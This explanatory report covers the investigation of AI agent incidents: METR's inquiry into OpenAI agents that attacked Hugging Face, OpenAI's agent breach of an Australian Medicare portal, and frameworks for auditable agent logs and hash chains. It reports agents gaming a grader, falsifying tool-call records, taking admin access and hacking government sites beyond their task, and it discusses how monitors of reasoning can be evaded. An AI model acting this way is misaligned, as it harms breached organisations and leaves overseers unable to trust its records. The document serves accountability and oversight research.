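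The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered. By the time OpenAI made it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board and might have been able to change or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that they did, because the attempts the investigators saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators could not check this against transcripts, because they had none from the last days before the copy was made.

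### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR concluded, mostly from the agents' written reasoning, that the agents' main goal was to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was secondary.

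The figures behind this conclusion come from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model classified the reasons each agent had written down, and an agent could have several. It found an interest in the grader for 97 agents and in solutions or records of earlier runs for 89. It classified the main motive as the grader for about 60% of agents and as solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

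OpenAI, by contrast, describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, though it also reports that concern about the grader kept many agents going. The agents' conduct is stronger evidence for METR's reading than the classifications are. The agents had a way to produce the answers days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so a search for answers can hardly be the whole explanation.

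Written reasoning also helps show whether an agent broke a rule knowingly. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others questioned whether the attack was ethical and then carried on, while a few declined to take part. These records make it difficult to blame the incident on a misunderstanding of the task.

The agents' instructions would help settle the point, but Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt. METR says the instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified weakness in the target software. Outsiders have to rely on that description, like someone judging the disputed email without the wording of rule 6.

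Investigators have some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. The agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but little into disguising their reasoning, even though it was in the same transcripts. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Text that an agent does not expect anyone to judge is better evidence of its motives than an explanation it gives when questioned.

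This confidence depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. An investigator who read only the reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the model had become more honest.

A motive that an agent states is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of a stated motive. When an agent writes that it wants to fool a grader and then tries to do so, its words and actions support each other. An investigator learns much less when an agent writes nothing about deceiving people, because its reasoning can leave a motive out. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents planning to evade human detection, but the tools used for the search were unreliable, so that finding should carry less weight than the agents' plainly stated interest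 in the grader.

An agent's motive can draw attention to decisions that people made, but it does not settle who should answer for the harm. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Whatever the agents' motives were, OpenAI chose to run these tasks with a model it had trained for persistence, give some agents very large budgets and leave its monitors of written reasoning switched off.

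### Who sets the terms of an investigation

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company investigated and responded.

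All seven questions are about the agents and their test. None covers who at OpenAI decided on 27 June that the run could continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July. The investigators could therefore establish much of what happened, including that many agents knew they were exceeding their task, but they had no mandate to determine who should be held responsible.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private version contained over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the report paraphrases some of the others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

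METR also acknowledges in a footnote that its investigators knew a hostile report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also shows why it is awkward for an independent investigation to depend on the developer's permission.

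Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, object that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body with the expertise to investigate serious AI incidents and the power to compel documents and testimony. It would work with organisations such as METR.

According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access that includes running the models involved and analysing their training data. It had less access than this at OpenAI, where the investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution against another breach, but it also prevented anyone from testing how the model would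 have behaved under slightly different instructions.

OpenAI also gave reasons for the other limits. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal server that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. When the investigators asked for broader data after their first visit, OpenAI replied that assembling all of it would take much more time. It later provided most of what they had requested.

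The dates make sense for a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but less so for a study of how the agents got out of control. The first messages between agents date from May, and agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. Even within the agreed period, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the earlier message board from the live system.

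METR defends the arrangement by pointing out that OpenAI let the team return twice, answered its questions and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It calls this an excellent precedent. The investigation gives some support to both sides. The team found the falsified tool calls because OpenAI was willing to provide more data, but the public report would have missed them if OpenAI had held to the original two days.

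A body with legal powers would still face missing entries, uncertain event times and more text than its staff could read. But it could choose its own questions, prevent the developer from editing its findings and require the people who made the decisions to explain them. Hugging Face has reported the breach to law enforcement, and several attorneys general have shown interest. Yet no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct, as Arnold and Llerena observe in Common Dreams.

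## The Medicare portal breach: tracing an agent from outside

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face had detected the intruders in its own systems and logged thousands of their actions, but Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of its breach from an email that OpenAI sent nearly three months later. Outside researchers have since tried to trace OpenAI's agents from publicly available records.

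### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from these documents. The table adds two later steps that the Guardian reported, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

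| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the reported weakness is real |
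| 15 September | Staff confirm it, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. When that failed, it turned to the Medicare portal, got in, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

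According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. In its review, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

Those findings come from OpenAI's reading of its own records. Services Australia confirmed that the weakness existed, so the agent could have got in as OpenAI described, but this does not show what the agent read. The portal's own logs, if complete, would be a better check. OpenAI offered the agency "supporting evidence" in its email, but the agency did not contact the company for details until twelve days later.

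### Three delays

The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had a record of the breach that nobody had examined. For at least 29, it knew about the breach but had not told the agency. The last nine days passed within the Australian government, after OpenAI had told the agency.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age, after the Hugging Face incident in July. The evidence was already in storage, but OpenAI had no particular reason to look for it, so better logging would not have helped. Longer retention was not needed either, because even the EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have preserved a log for long enough.

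Monitoring agents while they run would shorten this delay far more than a later search. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it should not. But this agent had a good reason to visit government statistics sites. A monitor has to detect when the agent goes from reading a public page to getting past its limits, and do so across an enormous number of runs.

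OpenAI says it waited the next 29 days because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Checking first has some merit, since a developer that reports every odd-looking run will send agencies many false alarms. But the portal still had the weakness in September, and someone else could have found it in the meantime. A two-line warning in August would have let the agency fix the weakness without knowing anything more about the agent.

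The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's security operations centre operates around the clock, but OpenAI had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and has said that Altman did not mention the breach.

The delay continued after staff read the email. It described a "security vulnerability", so they first tested whether the problem was real, as they would with any tip about a software flaw. That took until 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it about four days later. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, offers an explanation. It found that the procedures for handling incidents suit malicious attacks but were not designed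 for an event like this one. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

The documents are much more exact about the agency than about OpenAI. They give the minute at which staff found the email and name the security chief who warned other executives. For OpenAI, they establish only that its security team had written up the breach "by" 12 August, so the first delay may have ended, and the second begun, before that date. They do not identify who at OpenAI decided to wait. The records differ because a senator could obtain the government's emails, while nobody in Australia has obtained OpenAI's. Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly can therefore be followed for the unread inbox, where parliament can question the people responsible. For the longer delays, the description can be no narrower than the company as a whole.

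### Tracing agents from public records

On the day the breach became public, researchers led by Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave, published evidence about what appear to be related agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of urlquery, a security service that opens web pages on request and publishes reports on them. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, but the agents had left a public record by using urlquery to reach pages that their own restrictions blocked.

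The records contain requests but no names. To link them to a developer, the researchers needed some activity whose owner they already knew, and they had it in a group of agents that had left messages on a public wiki. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The researchers then compared the two sets of activity on three points:

- targets, since many requests in the urlquery records sought data from the same sources as the wiki agents;
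- tactics, since both sets of agents used the same unusual ways of getting round obstacles;
- timing, since the main wave of urlquery activity collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki.

On this basis, Cable and colleagues tied two of three attempted hacks to the OpenAI agents, one against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and one against Data USA, a site for American public statistics. They did not directly link the agents to the third, against a digital library at the University of New Mexico. They have higher confidence in the evidence from March 2026 onwards, when requests show agents adapting step by step as each approach failed. They have only moderate confidence that the same agents made some requests from November 2025, which sought the same sources in simpler ways.

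Timing is probably the most persuasive of the three. Two developers could easily set their agents similar research questions, and agents that meet the same obstacle may find the same way round it. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for two streams of activity stopping on the same day. But the argument still depends on OpenAI's confirmation that the wiki agents were its own. Without that, the researchers would have had a convincing account of one group of agents but no way to identify its owner, which was Hugging Face's position in July.

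A week later the same team published a second set of cases, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), with other kinds of matching evidence. It used a Portuguese web archive that had stored copies of agents' requests. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. The year, the measure and the four states in these requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google test of how well AI systems find obscure facts. The question is which of the four states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment.

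This is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but not of who ran them, because any developer can use a public test. More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points towards OpenAI, although anyone could add such a tag. An identifier that developers had to attach and others could verify would be stronger evidence than a label the agents may have made up.

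Cable and colleagues decline to attribute a similar case in Canada to any developer with confidence. Agents sent 899 requests to the national archives, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests were crude attempts to break in. The methods and timing match activity that the team attributes to OpenAI, but the researchers evidently consider that match insufficient by itself. Their caution here is a reason to take their firmer attributions seriously.

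The company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours on the same question, also using only public data. Its report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), found that agents had reached test versions of several websites, including one belonging to the Australian health institute, and had obtained data from some of them. As far as the team knows, all of the data was already public. The two investigations broadly agree, but they used some of the same records, including the urlquery reports and the wiki, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate records.

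Both teams acknowledge gaps in their records. Majid and colleagues report that some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so nobody can rule out from public data that the agents reached sensitive information. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the hacking attempts in their first set succeeded, but they could not see private scans or anything the agents did by other routes. An administrator of the wiki deleted a page on which an agent had asked others for help with the Australian health data, and investigators can read it today only because somebody happened to keep a copy.

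This evidence also doesn't directly cover the Medicare breach. The scans from Transluce's first set concern the health institute's site, not the Medicare portal, and they date from 20 and 21 June. In the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent tried the health institute before it entered the portal on 19 June, so the scans may come from other runs on the same or a similar task. Public data can link OpenAI's agents to activity around Australian health statistics in the week of the breach, which makes OpenAI's account more believable, but the evidence that its agent breached the portal comes from OpenAI itself.

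Outsiders had the same problem as OpenAI, on a smaller scale. The scan reports were public from the start, and anyone who had searched them in June could have seen the attempts on the health institute and warned it, but as far as is known nobody did.

### Whether reporting laws would have helped

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, but none would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach sooner than it did.

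Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Shorter limits apply to deaths and to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article would not have covered the Medicare breach. An internal agent that looks up health spending is not a high-risk system, and the rules for most high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027. Serious incidents are events such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights law, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal data. Reports also go to the authority of the EU country where the incident occurred, and this breach occurred in Australia.

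Of the four laws, only California's SB 53 was fully in operation in June 2026, and OpenAI is based in California. It gives developers of the most capable models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophic risk has led to harm. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

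The agents that got around their restrictions come closest to that last category, but the breach would probably not have counted. Getting around a restriction is not the same as deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could fairly argue that reading a statistics server's settings does not make a catastrophe much more likely.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours from when the developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so the same doubt would arise. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, takes effect on the same day, and from 2028 will also require annual independent audits of large developers. Auditors could ask whether a developer searches its old runs for signs of trouble, which none of the reporting deadlines require, but annual audits are too infrequent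 to catch a particular breach within weeks.

Suppose that the breach had counted under all of these laws and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under a 15-day limit, two weeks before the email, or by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, 26 days before the email. The report would still have gone to an American or European authority. Neither the EU article nor the Californian law requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent has entered, so Services Australia would have depended on a foreign official to pass on the warning.

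Deadlines of this kind can shorten only the time between a developer discovering a problem and reporting it. They don't help when an agency leaves its email unread, and they wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI looked, because the clock starts when the developer knows. A company that never reviews its old runs will rarely have anything to report. OpenAI chose to search billions of runs and ended up with a scandal, so a law that heavily penalizes late reports but doesn't require searches could encourage other developers to look less carefully. Requiring checks within a fixed time of each run would avoid this, but it would be expensive, and someone would have to decide what the checks must look for.

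High reporting thresholds keep authorities from receiving so many reports of failed access attempts that they stop reading them. In the Medicare breach, however, an agent took non-public data from a government system without permission. A narrower category for such cases need not produce too many reports. It could require a short first notice to the victim and a fuller report later. Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report, and the same approach would also have addressed OpenAI's reason for waiting.

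### Australia's response

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the delay as soon as the breach became known. The government set up a taskforce and commissioned the rapid review. PM&C found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", though it described the company as constructive afterwards. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. This category would cover the Medicare breach without requiring proof of injury or catastrophe.

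The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting requirements but set no rule or starting date. On the same day, ministers announced plans that go further. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new AI safety regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber security incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Which of the delays the law can cover will depend on how many hours or days "rapidly" means, and whether that period starts when a company discovers an incident or when it should have discovered it.

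A joint parliamentary committee had been studying AI since August. In an October letter to Albanese, it recommended placing independent experts within leading AI developers to report safety findings and incidents. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting in Australia. Experts on site could have told the Australian government about the breach in August, without waiting for OpenAI to finish its investigation. They might also have pressed the company to search its records earlier, if their terms, unlike METR's, let them choose what to examine.

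The committee's final report followed in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supports a safety regulator and proposes a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. None of the recommendations is law yet.

Whether OpenAI broke existing Australian law remains unsettled. Several Australian experts called for a prosecution. At the press conference on 10 November, a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically committed an offence, and he did not answer directly. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI had asked its agent only to research medical spending. A complete transcript would not solve this problem, because it could prove that the agent knowingly exceeded its limits without showing that any person had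 the required intent.

Under one of the accepted recommendations, officials are to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. A court would then have less need to establish what anyone at OpenAI intended on 19 June. It would need to know which restrictions OpenAI had put on the agent before that date, whether anyone had tested them, and what staff did after they saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Transcripts of the agent's run would not contain most of this information.

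## Five conditions for auditing an agent, and how far current systems meet them

In both incidents, investigators discovered that the records lacked information only when they needed it. Nian and colleagues try to work out in advance what an agent's records must contain. They start from the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and ask what evidence each part of it requires. They also present three sets of measurements to support their view that agents should be auditable.

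### From a verdict to five conditions

The verdict has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it happened. The finding, ν (nu), is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated rule. The responsible component or chain of components is r, and σ (sigma) is whatever protects the record against later changes. Each part depends on a condition, and each condition has two metrics.

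| Part | Condition | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields stored for each |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total size of the missing phases |
| ν | Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record; delay until the record reveals a violation |
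| r | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task; average length of the recovered chain |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Strength of protection, from level 0 to level 3; time needed to verify the record |

The email run from the opening example had four relevant actions: the customer query, the blocked attempt, employee B's approval and the final send. The seven-line trace records all of them, so it scores 4/4 for coverage. The shorter trace omits the block and the approval, so it scores 2/4. Even a log with full coverage can lack the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct an action. For the email that was sent, the auditor needs at least the time, outcome, address and text, but the seven-line trace has only the time and outcome.

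The run divides naturally into five phases: preparation, the blocked attempt, the rewrite, the approval and sending. An auditor with the shorter trace would recognise only preparation and sending, because the rewrite looks like a first draft. Lifecycle coverage therefore falls to 2/5, and the missing phases contain four of the run's seven steps. The number of missing steps is needed as well because a missing phase could contain one step or a thousand.

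The responsibility chain for the final send runs from the email tool through the agent to employee A. The trace shows this whole chain, but the chain doesn't include whoever set up the agent's access to customer records. The metric counts only the unbroken part of the chain nearest the action. If an agent hands work to another agent and the handover isn't logged, the recovered chain stops there, even if the employee at the other end appears in the log. Whether anyone in the chain caused the harm is a separate question that usually takes experiments to answer.

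Evidence integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed, as in a plain text file like the email trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, cryptographic hashes link the entries, and at level 3, each entry is also digitally signed.

Several of these metrics are hard to use in an audit because they compare the record with what really happened. A developer can know that in a test, but an auditor investigating a disputed run usually has only the record. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their measure of phases cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, so they suggest marking the start and end of each phase. Otherwise an auditor needs an independent source, as METR had when it checked messages from the agents' board against OpenAI's transcripts.

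### One missing field

A rule can also be undecidable, meaning that the record doesn't show whether the agent kept or broke it. Suppose the company allows the agent to send an email only if an employee has approved its exact text. To check this, an auditor needs the approval and evidence identifying both the text employee B saw and the text the agent sent.

The seven-line trace records B's "yes" and the sending of draft 2, but neither approval line identifies the text that B saw. The agent broke the rule if it sent a different version from the one it showed B, and the trace doesn't show whether it did. More lines about timing, token counts and database queries would not settle this.

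Nian and colleagues state this generally as Proposition 1. A rule is undecidable from a record if any field the rule requires is missing from the entries for every step that could supply it. This follows directly from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only if the record contains all the required fields. They admit that the result is not deep, but in practice it means that designers should start with the rules someone may want to check and derive the log's fields from them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to work in this order.

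The proposition is stricter than a real audit would require. If B had answered "no" and the agent had sent the email anyway, the agent would have broken the rule whichever version B saw. An auditor can also look beyond the company's log. R's copy of the email contains the text that the agent sent, though not the text shown to B. Storing a short fingerprint of that text with the approval, in one extra field, would fill the gap.

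The framework also covers only "structural policies", which are rules that software can check from recorded fields, such as "This tool requires prior approval." It does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule depends on what the text means in context. R's complaint is about an improper disclosure, so even if a company met all five conditions, a person might still need to read the email and judge it.

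### What the 617 findings measure

Nian and colleagues use a scan by *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) to show that current systems fall short. The program checks an agent's Python code and configuration for risky data flows, exposed credentials and excessive privileges, without running the agent. Its scan of six well-known open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The program rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it.

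The paper argues that an agent that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This has some merit, because an attacker who can run commands through an insecure tool may also be able to alter the log. But the 617 findings don't measure how many log entries are missing, since an agent could record every call in full, or none at all, whether or not its tools are secure.

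Static findings are also only possible problems. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, a later version of the same program reported 680 findings, and automatic sorting set aside 615 as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its plugins, so the false-positive rate may be much lower for the six projects. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that *Agent Audit* found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents.

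The figure of 617 is therefore weak evidence about auditability. A more direct study would count how many tool calls in each project produce a log entry and record which fields each entry contains. The paper lists predicting such gaps from code as an open problem.

### A checkpoint before each action

The second set of measurements is stronger because it comes from a working mechanism. Aegis, also built by members of the team, sits between a model's request to use a tool and the software that carries it out. It extracts the text from the request, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and writes a signed entry in a hash chain.

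Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the team had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the added delay.

The burden is greater when people must review the held calls. If false alarms are independent, a turn with ten tool calls, like the one in OpenAI's tracing guide, would produce at least one false alarm about one time in nine. Each held call waits for a person, and employee B took more than three minutes to answer. Many false alarms would also encourage reviewers to approve calls without reading them.

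The published list of what the 8.3 milliseconds covers does not mention waiting for the entry to reach permanent storage. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) measured that wait for Oathpost, a checkpoint that stores each decision before announcing it. Under light load, storing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. These figures come from one laptop, so they are not a general limit. That rate would be ample for an office's email agent, but a company with a thousand agents, each making a call every ten seconds, would need 100 decisions a second.

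Aegis satisfies four of the five conditions fairly directly. It covers responsibility only partly, because it records which agent made the call but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it.

### Recovering authorship from the text

The third set of measurements covers cases where the logs are gone and only the agents' text remains. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key. Their method slightly shifts the probabilities from which a language model chooses each token, in a pattern derived from the key. An auditor who holds all the keys later compares each stretch of text with every agent's pattern and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

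With four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two general language models given only the text scored below 33%. Older watermarks, adapted to give each agent its own key, scored 74% to 84%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from watermarking in general, and the new method adds a few percentage points.

Identifying which agent wrote a passage is easier than identifying which agent's mistake made the task fail. In another test, a language model read transcripts of failed runs and had to name the agent responsible.

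| Condition | Responsible agent correctly named |
|---|---|
| Watermarked transcripts with agents' names | 33% to 54% |
| Names removed, then recovered from the watermark | 21.5% to 24.5% |
| Names removed, no watermark | 0% to 4.2% |

The ranges cover reading the transcript all at once, step by step, and by repeatedly halving it. Recovery greatly improves on having no names, but more than three in four answers are still wrong. Such answers might help an engineer decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable to justify penalising anyone.

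The method also requires every agent to apply its key while it writes. Heavy rewording weakens the signal, and the experiments did not test agents that try to remove or forge the watermark. In the email case, the watermark could show that the company's agent wrote the text, provided employee B had not rewritten most of it, but it could not reveal the blocked first attempt. Nian and colleagues accept that recovery does not replace a good log.

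They also acknowledge a larger gap. All three sets of measurements use tools from their own group, and nobody in the group has yet measured all five conditions on one deployed system and reached a verdict on a known violation. The measurements show that some of the parts work separately.

### How a hash chain works

The fifth condition, evidence integrity, usually relies on hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a code of fixed length. Changing one character produces a different code, and finding another text with the same code should be infeasible. In a hash chain, each code depends on the current entry and on the code before it:

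h_i = H(h_{i−1}, record_i)

With four entries from the email run and a fixed starting value h0, the chain looks like this:

```
record 1   draft 1 blocked by rule 6     h1 = H(h0, record 1)
record 2   approval requested from B     h2 = H(h1, record 2)
record 3   B answers yes                 h3 = H(h2, record 3)
record 4   draft 2 sent                  h4 = H(h3, record 4)
```

Suppose an employee later changes record 1 from "blocked" to "allowed". When an auditor recalculates h1 from the altered entry, the result doesn't match the stored value. If the employee replaces h1 as well, h2 fails to match, and so on down the chain. Deleting record 2 from the middle also causes a mismatch.

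However, someone who can edit record 1 can often edit everything after it. The employee can recalculate all four hashes to produce a false chain that passes every check. Signatures prevent this if the employee does not have the signing key. They protect less against the company itself, which may hold the key and could re-sign a rewritten history. To guard against that, someone outside the company needs a copy of h4 from before the dispute. Level 3 on the paper's scale does not require an outside copy, so a company may be able to rewrite even a log at the highest level undetected.

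A chain also cannot reveal an event that never entered it. If the system had not recorded the block, the other three entries would still form a valid chain. It cannot detect an entry that was false from the start either, like the tool calls that some of OpenAI's agents falsified.

Records can also disappear from the end of the chain undetected. If record 4 is missing, hashes h1 to h3 still match, and nothing in the file shows that an email was sent. A crash can cause this without an attacker. Shaw set a database to confirm entries before they reached the disk, then forced it to crash in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that the requesting software had already received, seven in total, and every chain still verified.

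Shaw tested the safer setting, which waits for the disk, in 65 runs with 13 kinds of induced failure and in five normal runs. Over 155,946 requests, the chain recorded every decision the system returned. But it also contained 287 decisions that never reached the requester and 4,548 that arrived after the two-second deadline, when the requesting software would normally have given up. An "allowed" entry in such a chain proves that the checkpoint made a decision but does not prove that the agent acted on it.

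### Two designs for the record

Two recent designs turn these ideas into formats that companies could adopt. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual's draft with no official standing, and the August version expires in February 2027. Ojewale and colleagues' design instead tracks a model through training, testing, approval and use, and they have built a small software library to show that it works.

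The draft requires twelve fields in every entry, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. Another mandatory field records whether the system wrote the entry before, during or after the action. If a check denies an action, the system must write the entry beforehand. High-risk systems under the EU AI Act must also do this for approved actions that send messages, move money or change outside systems. An entry written only afterwards cannot prove that a check came before the action.

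Ojewale and colleagues pay more attention to human decisions. Their log has entries for approvals, exceptions to normal controls, and formal statements such as a confirmation of licensing. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason for the decision and its limits. Managers add these entries with a short command, so the log lacks any decision they fail to enter.

| Question about the email | Draft for agent runs | Design for a model's lifecycle |
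|---|---|---|
| Did a check block draft 1? | Yes, in an entry written beforehand | Possibly, as a safeguard alert |
| What did draft 2 contain? | Hash only | Hash or redacted summary, with a link to fuller logs |
| Did employee B approve it? | Optional field | No specific entry |
| Which model was running? | Optional field | Yes |
| Who approved the agent's access to customer records? | No | Yes, if somebody entered the approval |

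The company would need both kinds of record, linked by a shared identifier for the deployed agent. It would also need to store the emails separately, because Sharif allows only hashes of inputs and outputs in the log, to protect privacy. If R produces the email, an auditor can check it against the hash, but nobody can work out what draft 1 said from its hash alone. Hashing also protects privacy less than Sharif suggests, because someone can hash likely names or phone numbers until one matches.

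The approval rule shows how easily a format can miss a necessary field. In the draft, a hash of what the agent showed the reviewer is optional, while a hash of what it sent to the tool is required. The two hashes match only if the reviewer saw exactly the same data in the same format, including the address and any technical settings. Otherwise they differ even when the text of the email is identical, and an auditor needs the stored originals to determine whether the rule was followed.

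For agents with verified identities, the draft recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log, because it has no incentive to leave anything out. That reasoning holds when the risk is an agent trying to fool its grader. But the company that runs the agent usually runs the gateway too, and it may have a strong incentive to omit records once a customer complains. An appendix suggests a better arrangement, in which a compliance team or outside auditor controls a second copy of the log that nobody can edit.

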